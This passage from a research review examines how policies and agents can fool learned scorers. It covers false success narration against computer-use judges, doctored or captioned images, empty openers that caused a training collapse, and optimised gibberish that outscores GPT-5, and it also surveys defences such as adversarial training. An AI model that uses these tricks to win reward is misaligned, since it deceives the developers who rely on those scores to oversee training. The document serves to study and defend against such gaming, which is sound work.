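They conclude that the scorer relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, in which the agent often declares success. The table only partly supports this, because removing the thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points, while removing the commands and outputs as well lowered it by another 3.8. Those outputs can include real test results, which a scorer should take into account.

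The developers also looked at the scorer's attention, a rough measure of which parts of the input influence a prediction. In one failed attempt that the scorer rated correct, attention was highest on passages where the agent wrote that the fix worked and that it had handled unusual cases. This is only one example, and high attention doesn't prove that those passages caused the rating. A more direct test would be to remove the agent's claims of success, or change a failing log to a passing one, and measure how much the score changes.

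The result would probably depend on whether the policy or the training software supplies the log. If the policy writes the log as part of its answer, it can invent one as easily as it can invent a citation. If the training software copies the output directly from the test program, the policy has to tamper with the tests or print something that looks like their output to fake a result.

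## False narration and doctored images in computer-use and image scoring

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents could learn tasks from people's choices between pairs of short clips, an early form of RLHF. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, one robot trained this way was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

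The unaltered picture didn't make clear how far the hand was from the object, and the evaluators had no other view. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

Computer-use agents raise a similar problem because the models that score them usually depend on screenshots. Many of these models also receive the agent's account of each step, and a false account can change the verdict even when every screenshot is genuine.

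### Scoring honest work from screenshots

Scorers make many mistakes on computer tasks even when nobody tries to mislead them. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, contains 272 recorded attempts by seven agents at tasks in ten categories of desktop software, such as spreadsheets, web browsers and image editors. Human annotators judged that 139 attempts succeeded and 133 failed.

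The team calls all seven of its scorers reward models, but six were judges, meaning vision-language models (language models that also take images) given grading instructions. The best was GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion parameters and which the team tried with two sets of instructions.

| Instructions to GLM-4.5V | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93% | 29% | 82% |
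| Strict | 77% | 17% | 80% |

The strict instructions nearly halved the false positive rate, but the judge then rejected many more successes, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

The seventh scorer was a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to evaluate computer use. It accepted only 20% of the successes and was 55% accurate, compared with 60% for the model it started from. Its training data covered 43 tasks, all in the Chrome browser, which probably explains why it did badly on other software.

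The team also examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors under the strict instructions. Faulty reasoning caused 36% of them and misread screenshots caused 30%. In one example, an agent struck through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't detect the omission. Another task was to compress an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size, so the judge couldn't check it. If the agent had stated a size in its account, that claim would have been the only evidence, whether or not it was true.

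Combining judges makes the verdicts more reliable. The team ran GLM-4.5V with both sets of instructions and a smaller model with the strict set, and counted a verdict only when all three agreed. About 90% of the accepted attempts were real successes, and 93% of the rejected ones were real failures. But judging from the published rates, the three agreed on only about 65% of the attempts. The team has not used this method to train an agent. Agreement would also be less reassuring if the same false claim could sway all three judges.

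### Invented progress beside genuine screenshots

*Gaming the Judge* (2026), by researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, tested how judges score an agent when its account is false. The researchers first ran two agents on 50 web tasks, both using GPT-5-mini. One had instructions to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and describe any problem as minor. The agents had nearly the same true success rate, but GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 points and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9 points.

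GPT-4o accepts many failed runs anyway, which explains part of that gap. The instructions could also have changed what the agents did, not just how they described it. The main experiment therefore kept the actions and screenshots fixed and changed only the text.

Each step in a recorded run contains a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and an action. The researchers took 800 runs on 659 web tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning at each step. Nine vision-language judges then graded the original and rewritten runs. The screenshots and actions stayed the same, so a judge that relied on them should have given the same verdict both times.

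Two of the five kinds of rewrite changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident or slow and careful. A third added progress the agent had not made, such as filters it had never applied. A fourth blamed the website for problems that had not occurred, and the fifth quietly redefined the task so that the agent's actions seemed to complete it.

In one run, the user wanted a hotel package starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the original run for that reason. It accepted the run after the agent's reasoning was rewritten to state that the agent had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed it, although the record still showed a click on 31 March.

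Invented progress raised the false positive rate the most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Confident wording typically added 5 to 10 points, and careful-sounding reasoning had less effect. The table gives results for four judges, including the effect of a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly.

| Judge | Successes accepted, original text | Failures accepted, original text | Rise in failures accepted with invented progress | Rise when warned |
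|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 91% | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| o4-mini | 80% | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |

GPT-4o accepted about 56% of the failed runs when they were described with invented progress. Compared with describing a failure honestly, inventing progress would raise an agent's chance of acceptance by 27 points without any improvement in the work. That is 44% of the 62 points the agent would gain by succeeding and describing the success honestly. With o4-mini as the scorer, inventing progress would gain only about 10% as much as succeeding.

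The paper mixes absolute and relative figures, which can make the results look more alarming than they are. A relative rise is the absolute rise divided by the starting rate. GPT-4o's 27-point rise is a relative rise of 94%. o4-mini's rise was only 7.5 points, but its starting rate was so low that the relative rise was 117%. This makes o4-mini look more vulnerable, although it still accepted only about 14% of the failed runs. The absolute rise matters more for training because it is the extra chance that a failed run earns the reward.

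The abstract's claim that false positive rates rise "by up to 90%" makes sense only as a relative increase. The conclusion attributes rises of 20 to 30 points to the judges in general, but the rates for the more robust judges rose by less than 10 points.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 decided whether 500 of the 800 runs had succeeded. The researchers compared its labels with one person's on 50 runs and found perfect agreement, but the figures they report for other models imply that only two or four of those runs were successes. If GPT-5 sometimes mislabels a success as a failure, this check would probably have missed it, and the false positive rates would be too high. But wrong labels can't explain why the judges changed their verdicts when only the text changed.

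### What warnings and extra checks recover

The warning removed about a third of GPT-4o's rise and more than half of the rises for Claude and o4-mini. The researchers then tried a rubric, which has the judge list the task's key requirements before grading. The rubric helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning, and several judges still had double-digit rises under either method.

More computation helped a little. Increasing the number of GPT-4o verdicts on each run from four to 32, with the majority deciding, reduced its reported rise from about 93% to 84%. These must be relative figures, since a rate that starts at 29% can't go up by 93 points. The absolute rise fell from roughly 27 points to 25.

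When these defences made judges better at resisting invented progress, the judges also recognised fewer real successes, often by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the defences mostly make judges stricter and don't help them tell real progress from invented progress. The strict instructions in *CUARewardBench* had much the same effect on honest runs.

Developers could instead remove the agent's reasoning from the input, but the reasoning also contains useful information. Without it, the share of successes that o4-mini recognised fell by about 13 percentage points, and precision improved little for most judges. The researchers think judges need the reasoning to interpret the actions, which seems plausible because a click on a numbered page element means little by itself.

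When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, so that GPT-4o only had to read, invented progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. The smaller rise suggests that difficulty with images contributes to the errors, but it isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also accepted false claims that it could have checked against the captions.

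Claude wrote these false accounts on instruction, not as a policy that had learned to write them in training. A policy trained against one of the judges might find wording that works better on that judge, or it might never find false claims that work. This matters in practice because researchers have already trained web agents on judges' verdicts.

A reward model trained without the agent's words may avoid some of the drawbacks of removing them. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the scorer receives only the user's instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 examples. Many of the public recordings showed only successes, so the team created examples of failure by pairing successful recordings with plausible instructions they did not fulfil.

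The model was right 84.7% of the time on the team's benchmark and recognised 87.7% of the successes, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for GPT-5.2. These figures come from different tasks than those in *Gaming the Judge*, so they don't prove that training fully makes up for the missing text. Still, a false narration can't affect a scorer that never receives it. The scorer could still be wrong when the screens are misleading or when success depends on something no screen shows, such as the size of the compressed image.

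### How much judges use the picture

False text is more likely to fool a judge that barely uses the picture. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) measured how much judges use the picture, with 1,804 samples built from 29 existing benchmarks. Most samples contain a question, an image and a model's answer, and 26 judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then spoiled part of the input and checked whether the score fell as it should.

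For each sample, they divided the fall in score by the largest possible fall. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, the measure is

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

An answer whose score drops from 9 to 5 gets 4/8, or 0.5. The average is 1 for a judge that always lowers its score to the minimum and 0 for one that never lowers it.

| Judge | Image replaced with a black one | Image swapped for an unrelated one | Question swapped for an unrelated one |
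|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Almost every judge noticed when the answer didn't fit the question, but many missed when it didn't fit the image. GPT-5.1 deducted only about a fifth of the possible points when there was nothing to see. LLaVA-Critic shows that training a model specifically as a judge doesn't guarantee it will catch these mismatches. Its 7-billion-parameter version did better than the larger one on both image tests.

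Because a judge that has to give a number may have no good way to respond to a black image, the team repeated the test on three judges and let them abstain. They abstained on 7% to 26% of the samples, and the overall results on the remaining samples changed little. Instructions to inspect the question, image and answer in turn raised the overall reliability score from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for a Qwen model, but hardly helped LLaVA-Critic.

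In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the images intact and added explanations to the answers. Their 14 judges assessed answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. The main set has 180 answers written by GPT-5.4 mini, 96 of them wrong. The judges had the image but no reference answer.

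Without an explanation, the judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification raised this to 70.3%, and step-by-step reasoning to 71.4%. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques did no better, at 70.1%, so a model can mislead a judge without trying to persuade it.

The judges also accepted more of the right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. To separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. If R is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, W is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve, then

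ability to tell right from wrong: d′ = z(R) − z(W)

strictness: c = ½ · (z(R) + z(W))

On average, a plain justification lowered R from 42.4% to 29.7% and W from 23.3% to 12.6%. Using these averages in the formulas raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each judge and also found that strictness clearly fell, while the average change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

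Moon and colleagues found that comments declaring code correct similarly made most of their judges more lenient. Here too, the leniency matters most when only some answers come with an explanation.

The effect varied widely between judges. When there was an explanation, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. It rose for the other two, by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of questions. GPT-5.4 mini, which had written the answers, rejected only 18% of the wrong ones even without an explanation.

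Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the problem. On 70 easy questions, the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time but rejected only 84% of the deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to 77%. Telling judges to decide conservatively helped some of them, by as much as about 23 points, but made one slightly worse.

### Pictures altered to raise the score

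In another test, Cai and colleagues also altered the picture by drawing a red box around the object named in the answer, even when it was the wrong object. On these questions, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when the answers came with no explanation, 57.5% when they came with an explanation alone, and 50.3% when they came with both the explanation and the box. The box makes the named object easy to find but adds no evidence that the answer is right.

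Altered images matter most for image generators, because the image itself is being scored. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight judges score how well 500 generated images matched their prompts. They built the set to include many poor matches, for example by asking the generator for four flamingos when the prompt said three. They then altered the images in eight ways, such as brightening them, adding black borders, drawing boxes around objects or writing the prompt on the image.

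The table shows average scores for indoor scenes, which were among the most affected.

| Judge | Unaltered | Instruction written on the image | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.89 (+6%) | 2.01 (+13%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.38 | 1.53 (+11%) | 1.38 (0%) |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.64 (+44%) | 2.05 (+80%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 2.95 | 3.17 (+7%) | 2.92 (−1%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 1.11 | 2.30 (+107%) | 1.42 (+28%) |

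Writing the instruction on the image was the most dependable method, raising each of these five judges' average score in every type of scene. Other alterations were less consistent. GPT-4o's average rose in only about two-thirds of the combinations of scene and alteration, so the abstract's claim that judges were "consistently inflating scores" is too strong. The percentage increases also look large partly because the starting scores were low.

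Hwang and colleagues made a second set of images from the same prompts and asked GPT-4.1 mini to choose between the sets. In four of the five types of scene, the first set won no more often than the second when neither was altered, but won more often after its images were altered. This is better evidence than a higher average score, which does not prove that the judge became worse at ranking images. The team did not measure how closely the scores followed human ratings.

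Warning GPT-4.1 mini to ignore superficial changes barely helped. Black borders raised its scores by 10.4% without the warning and 10.1% with it. Asking it to reason step by step reduced that increase to 7.4%, but boxes, which had lowered scores by 1.0%, now raised them by 4.1%.

A later study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller effects from these simple edits. It tested LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B with six methods of scoring image quality, including Hwang and colleagues' prompt. Boxes and borders raised or lowered the average score by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. Overlaid text raised it by about 1 point at most, except with one scoring method, where it rose by 8.

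The studies used different models and images, which could explain some of the disagreement. Many of Hwang and colleagues' images were deliberately poor matches with low scores, so their scores had plenty of room to rise. Under the same prompt, the images in the later study already averaged 81 to 85 out of 100. The later study also used translucent overlaid text. The 2025 results may therefore apply mainly to images that fail the instruction, although a false boost would also do the most harm for those images.

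Wang and colleagues had much more success with changes that people can hardly see. Their program had full access to the judge model's weights and searched for pixel changes that would raise the score, none larger than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For Qwen, this raised quality scores by 9 to 14 points. Safety scores for 750 unsafe images rose more, by 17 to 55 points depending on the scoring method. In one case, the average went from 28 to 83. Random noise had much less effect on nearly all of these scores, so the gains came from the particular pattern of changes.

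Most of these scorers were judges, but Wang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Reward, a reward model trained on human preferences. When they gave it unsafe images optimised against Qwen2.5-VL, the model LLaVA-Reward was built from, the average safety score it assigned rose from 34.8 to 61.7. Overlaid text lowered the score slightly, so preference training may have protected LLaVA-Reward from this cruder edit, though not from the optimised one.

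Images optimised against Qwen raised the scores GPT-5 gave by only 0.02 to 0.7 points out of 100, depending on the prompt. A change that small would rarely matter, although Wang and colleagues describe it as successfully deceiving a proprietary model. The risk is greater for a scorer whose weights are public, or one built from a public model. Wang and colleagues did not train an image generator against any scorer, so they didn't test whether ordinary training would find such patterns.

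### Doctored screenshots of computer tasks

None of these studies appears to have tested doctored screenshots of a computer task. *Gaming the Judge* changed the text but not the screenshots. Hwang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues altered images, but their judges rated image quality or safety. Lee and colleagues cite collections of app screenshots, so some of their altered images may show app screens, but their judges graded answers to questions, not whether an agent had finished a task. Other researchers may have run such a test, but these results can't substitute for one.

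How much the gap matters depends on who takes the screenshots. The software that runs the task normally takes them, so the agent can't edit the pixels. But an agent can often change what is on the screen, much as the robot changed what the camera could see. For example, the agent could write a page that looks like a booking confirmation and open it before the last screenshot. That screenshot would be genuine, and a scorer with no other view of the computer might be unable to tell that the booking didn't exist.

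*Gaming the Judge* used web tasks partly because the agent could not manipulate the environment in this way. The paper cautions that its findings may not carry over to tasks where agents edit files or run code. Text written on images raised scores in Hwang and colleagues' tests, so a false message on a screen might well affect a judge too. It would be less likely to fool a scorer that opens the booking site and looks for the reservation, an approach covered in a later section.

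## Empty answers and meaningless text that score high

Even judges given the right answer for comparison have accepted blank spaces, lone punctuation marks and opening phrases with no solution after them, and policies have learned to produce such answers. Scalar reward models have a related weakness, though so far researchers have had to search for the text that exploits it.

### A training run that collapsed

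Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and output yes or no. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply.

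The team then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, its entire answer was the same short phrase, the kind that introduces a line of reasoning. Nearly all the other answers were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct, although they contained nothing to compare with the reference.

Unlike fake citations, empty answers and meaningless text make no claims, so a judge that scores them highly can't have been persuaded by a false one.

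### How often judges accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues next tried ten empty answers on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were just the opening words of an answer, in English or other languages. The questions came from five test sets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general subjects. Every judge had the reference answer.

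The table shows false positive rates. The third and fourth columns give each judge's average rate over the ten answers on its best and worst test sets. The last column gives the highest rate for any one empty answer on any test set.

| Judge | Average | Best test set | Worst test set | Worst single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 66.2% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 55.0% | 85.6% | 92.0% |
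| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 51.4% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 3.6% | 21.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 3.9% | 22.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 0.7% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 4.6% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.6% | 37.3% |

The stronger models rejected nearly all empty answers on some test sets but not on others. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% of the empty answers to competition problems but 17.6% of those to school arithmetic. Claude did the opposite, accepting 4.7% on the arithmetic and 28.2% on the competition problems. Someone who tested either judge only on the set where it did well could easily conclude that it was safe.

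For training, the last column matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one answer that the grader accepts. General-Verifier, a model that other researchers fine-tuned for this kind of grading, rejected most of the ten answers almost every time, but it accepted one opener on 87% of the competition problems.

Larger judges in the Qwen2.5 family did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, then rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges for this reason. But that advice is based on one model family, and o1 and Claude did at least as well on average as Qwen2.5-7B.

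Large judges may solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer. If so, hiding the question should lower the false positive rate, and it did. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 54% to zero on the competition problems, but only from 62% to 50% on one of the general sets. Hiding the question also makes judging harder outside mathematics, where a judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

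Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. On school arithmetic, the smaller model's rate rose from 13% to 88%. These increases would fit the team's explanation, since a judge that reasons at length has more opportunity to solve the problem itself, but the team did not test this.

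### Teaching a judge to reject openers

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 training examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a yes-or-no label. They picked 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just announces what the solution will do, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples and called the results Master-RMs. None of the ten test answers appeared in the added data.

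Other researchers had already fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples, so comparing the two versions shows what the extra 20,000 contributed. The last two columns show accuracy on a public benchmark for judges with reference answers and on its harder version.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst single answer | Accuracy | Accuracy, harder version |
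|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| After 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| After 180,000, with truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, although the first judge also used a different grading prompt. Adding the truncated answers mainly helped with the remaining bad cases, which are the ones a policy would exploit. Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed. The labels for the original 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which had accepted the collapsed policy's answers, but its labels for real attempts were evidently good enough to train a smaller model that was more robust than Qwen.

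The repair doesn't cover every attack. When *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) applied the same recipe to another judge, the judge still accepted 15.0% of attacks held out of its training, compared with 10.0% after training on a more varied set of attacks found by automatic search.

### Which loophole a policy finds

A high false positive rate does not mean that a policy will collapse. The policy must also produce the empty answer often enough for training to reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

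exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

Exposure is the expected number of rewards a pattern earns per step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 0.5% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. One that makes up 2% of answers and gets past the judge only 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, so the policy should exploit it first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

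Lyu and colleagues had to make the patterns more common to test the prediction, because their starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer only 19 times in 174,760 tries. They fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by such patterns, and then trained it against seven judges with reference answers. In the 12 runs where the policy learned to exploit the judge, the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure, but had the highest false positive rate in only six.

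They repeated the test with two patterns, which made up less than 4% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure predicted which one won in all six runs. Without any added patterns, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed even without added patterns. It started from a raw text predictor instead of a model tuned to follow instructions, so bare openers may have been more common from the beginning, but nobody seems to have measured that.

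Question difficulty mattered too. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the policy answers each question several times and training compares the answers within that group. If a judge accepts a share q of eight answers, the push towards each accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Training reinforces an accepted answer with a weight of 2.5 when the judge accepts only one of the eight answers in a group, but with a weight of only 0.35 when it accepts seven. An empty answer to a hard question may be the only one in its group that gets a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. All the exploitation in these experiments occurred on hard questions.

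These results also show why a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a policy can exploit it. One judge graded 98% of ordinary answers correctly, and the model its developers built it from graded 93% correctly. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard questions and the less accurate one in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted the common patterns more often. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern, and each time the policy exploited another.

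Newer judges seem harder to fool with such simple answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 patterns.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Scorers that output a number or a class directly may resist simple patterns better than judges that write out a verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a study in which such patterns fooled the judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while the direct scorers stayed robust. Some of that robustness may be strictness, because the review also reports that one reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in another test but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

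A deliberate search can also defeat scalar reward models. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, April 2026) reported meaningless text that outscored GPT-5's answers. The main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 reward model, which Malik and colleagues had ranked first on RewardBench 2.

The attacker was another language model. A fixed table swapped each token it wrote for a different one, which turned readable sentences into a jumble, and the reward model scored the jumble as an answer to the prompt. Reinforcement learning then made the attacker more likely to write text that had scored well. The attacker needed only the scores and had no access to the reward model's weights.

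Zhang and colleagues tried two such tables on two reward models. They tested each attack with 800 answers to 100 prompts and counted how often the gibberish beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Skywork-V2-Llama, average score | Beats GPT-5 | Skywork-V2-Qwen, average score | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | | +8.1 | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
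| Gibberish, first table | +33.6 | 97.6% | +16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second table | +43.8 | 100% | +14.8 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gibberish's largest lead, about 26 points, corresponds to odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer it. One published example was supposed to be a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. It consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

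The comparisons used to train a reward model constrain its scores only for answers similar to the ones people compared. The data doesn't prevent the model from scoring very different answers much too high, and optimisation can search for answers with these inflated scores.

The row for random tokens shows that being far from the data is not enough to get a high score. The swapping was not enough either. Before the attacker was trained, text from the second table averaged −18.2 and beat GPT-5's answers about 1% of the time. The scores were also erratic. The gibberish from the first table scored above +30 at its full 2,048 tokens, but about +7 when Zhang and colleagues cut it to 1,792.

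This attack doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would end in gibberish. The attacker could write fluent sentences, which the table then turned into nonsense. A policy in ordinary training has no such table, so it would have to write the nonsense itself, and its starting weights make that extremely unlikely.

### Training on answers that fool the reward model

Developers can use adversarial training, in which they look for bad answers that score high and train the reward model to score them low. This changes the whole reward model, unlike the edit in *HARVE* (2026), which changes only the reward head.

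The difficulty is to find bad answers without paying people to check every candidate, because many answers score high for good reasons. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model for this. It trains an attacker to write answers that the two models disagree about. If r₁ is the score from the target and r₂ the score from the second model, both on a common scale, the attacker's reward is

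r₁ − λ · r₂

as long as r₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts far more than an especially high score from the target.

Disagreement is a good sign of poor quality only when it is large. In a test where a third, larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding bad answers but would add noise if used as a penalty during ordinary training.

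Researchers attacked three leading reward models and had people compare the attacker's high-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. People judged the high-scoring answer worse in 100% of pairs for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. When a policy was instead trained against the same reward models for three times as long as usual, the higher-scoring answer was worse in only 18% to 24% of pairs. In their synthetic test, the overtrained policy's answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

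One of the three reward models gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

To repair a reward model, the team paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with better-than-average ordinary answers and marked the ordinary ones as preferred. They trained a new reward model from scratch on these pairs and the original data, then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacker's answers were too similar to one another.

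In later RLHF runs on real preference data, policies trained against the repaired model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In the synthetic test, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that training stayed safe for longer. The whole process took 672 processor-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

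Rewarding an attacker for finding answers on which two reward models disagree can miss fabricated evidence. Neither model can look up a citation, so both will probably make the same mistake about a convincing fake. Suppose λ, the weight on the second model's score, is 10. If a gibberish answer scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model, the attacker's reward is 1 + 20 = 21. If an answer with a convincing fake citation scores 1 with both, the reward is 1 − 10 = −9, and training steers the attacker away from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss errors that all the reward models share.

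### Two later methods, and the cost in accuracy

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which generates answers that a reward model scores wrongly, without needing a second reward model. It starts with a language model that has learned people's preferences and, at each step, chooses from that model's most likely next tokens, favouring those that lower the reward model's score. This should produce a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To get bad answers with high scores, REFORM starts with a model trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score.

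Pathmanathan and Huang expanded the reward model's training data by about 10% with answers it had ranked wrongly. The retrained models were on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Best-of-16, PPO and DPO all produced policies at least as good as before, according to an automated judge of harmfulness.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) argue that training against one attack gives little protection from others, so they combined several. Their training data included misspelt or reordered words, tokens chosen to raise the score, and irrelevant sentences. They penalised the reward model whenever it scored an altered answer above the original. They also added small disturbances to the numbers that represent each token inside the model.

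The combined training made attacks harder but usually didn't prevent them. Tamber and colleagues edited each rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one, for up to 512 rounds. Simple spelling and word edits succeeded 93% of the time against the ordinary reward model and 63% against the retrained one. When another language model suggested plausible replacement words, the success rate fell only from 99% to 97% after retraining, although the attack needed more edits. Irrelevant sentences had seldom raised the score even before the training.

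Policies trained against the more robust reward models drifted less from their starting point and gave somewhat better answers than policies trained against the ordinary reward model. An automated judge preferred the first group's answers about 46% of the time and the second group's 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest tied.

The cost in ordinary accuracy was small for all three methods:

| Method | Test of ordinary accuracy | Before | After |
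|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues | RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang | BeaverTails safety data | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Combined training, Tamber and colleagues | Average of two benchmarks | 63.3% | 62.9% |

REFORM's two test sets had only 512 pairs each, so its losses amount to about three pairs on one set and nine on the other. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

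As far as the published results show, nobody has tested any of the three methods against Zhang and colleagues' attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on their gibberish as future work.

### Whether a KL penalty is enough

A KL penalty might stop these high scores from mattering in practice, because it lowers the reward for text that the policy's starting version would almost never write. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used a KL penalty in training, so their results don't show whether it would.

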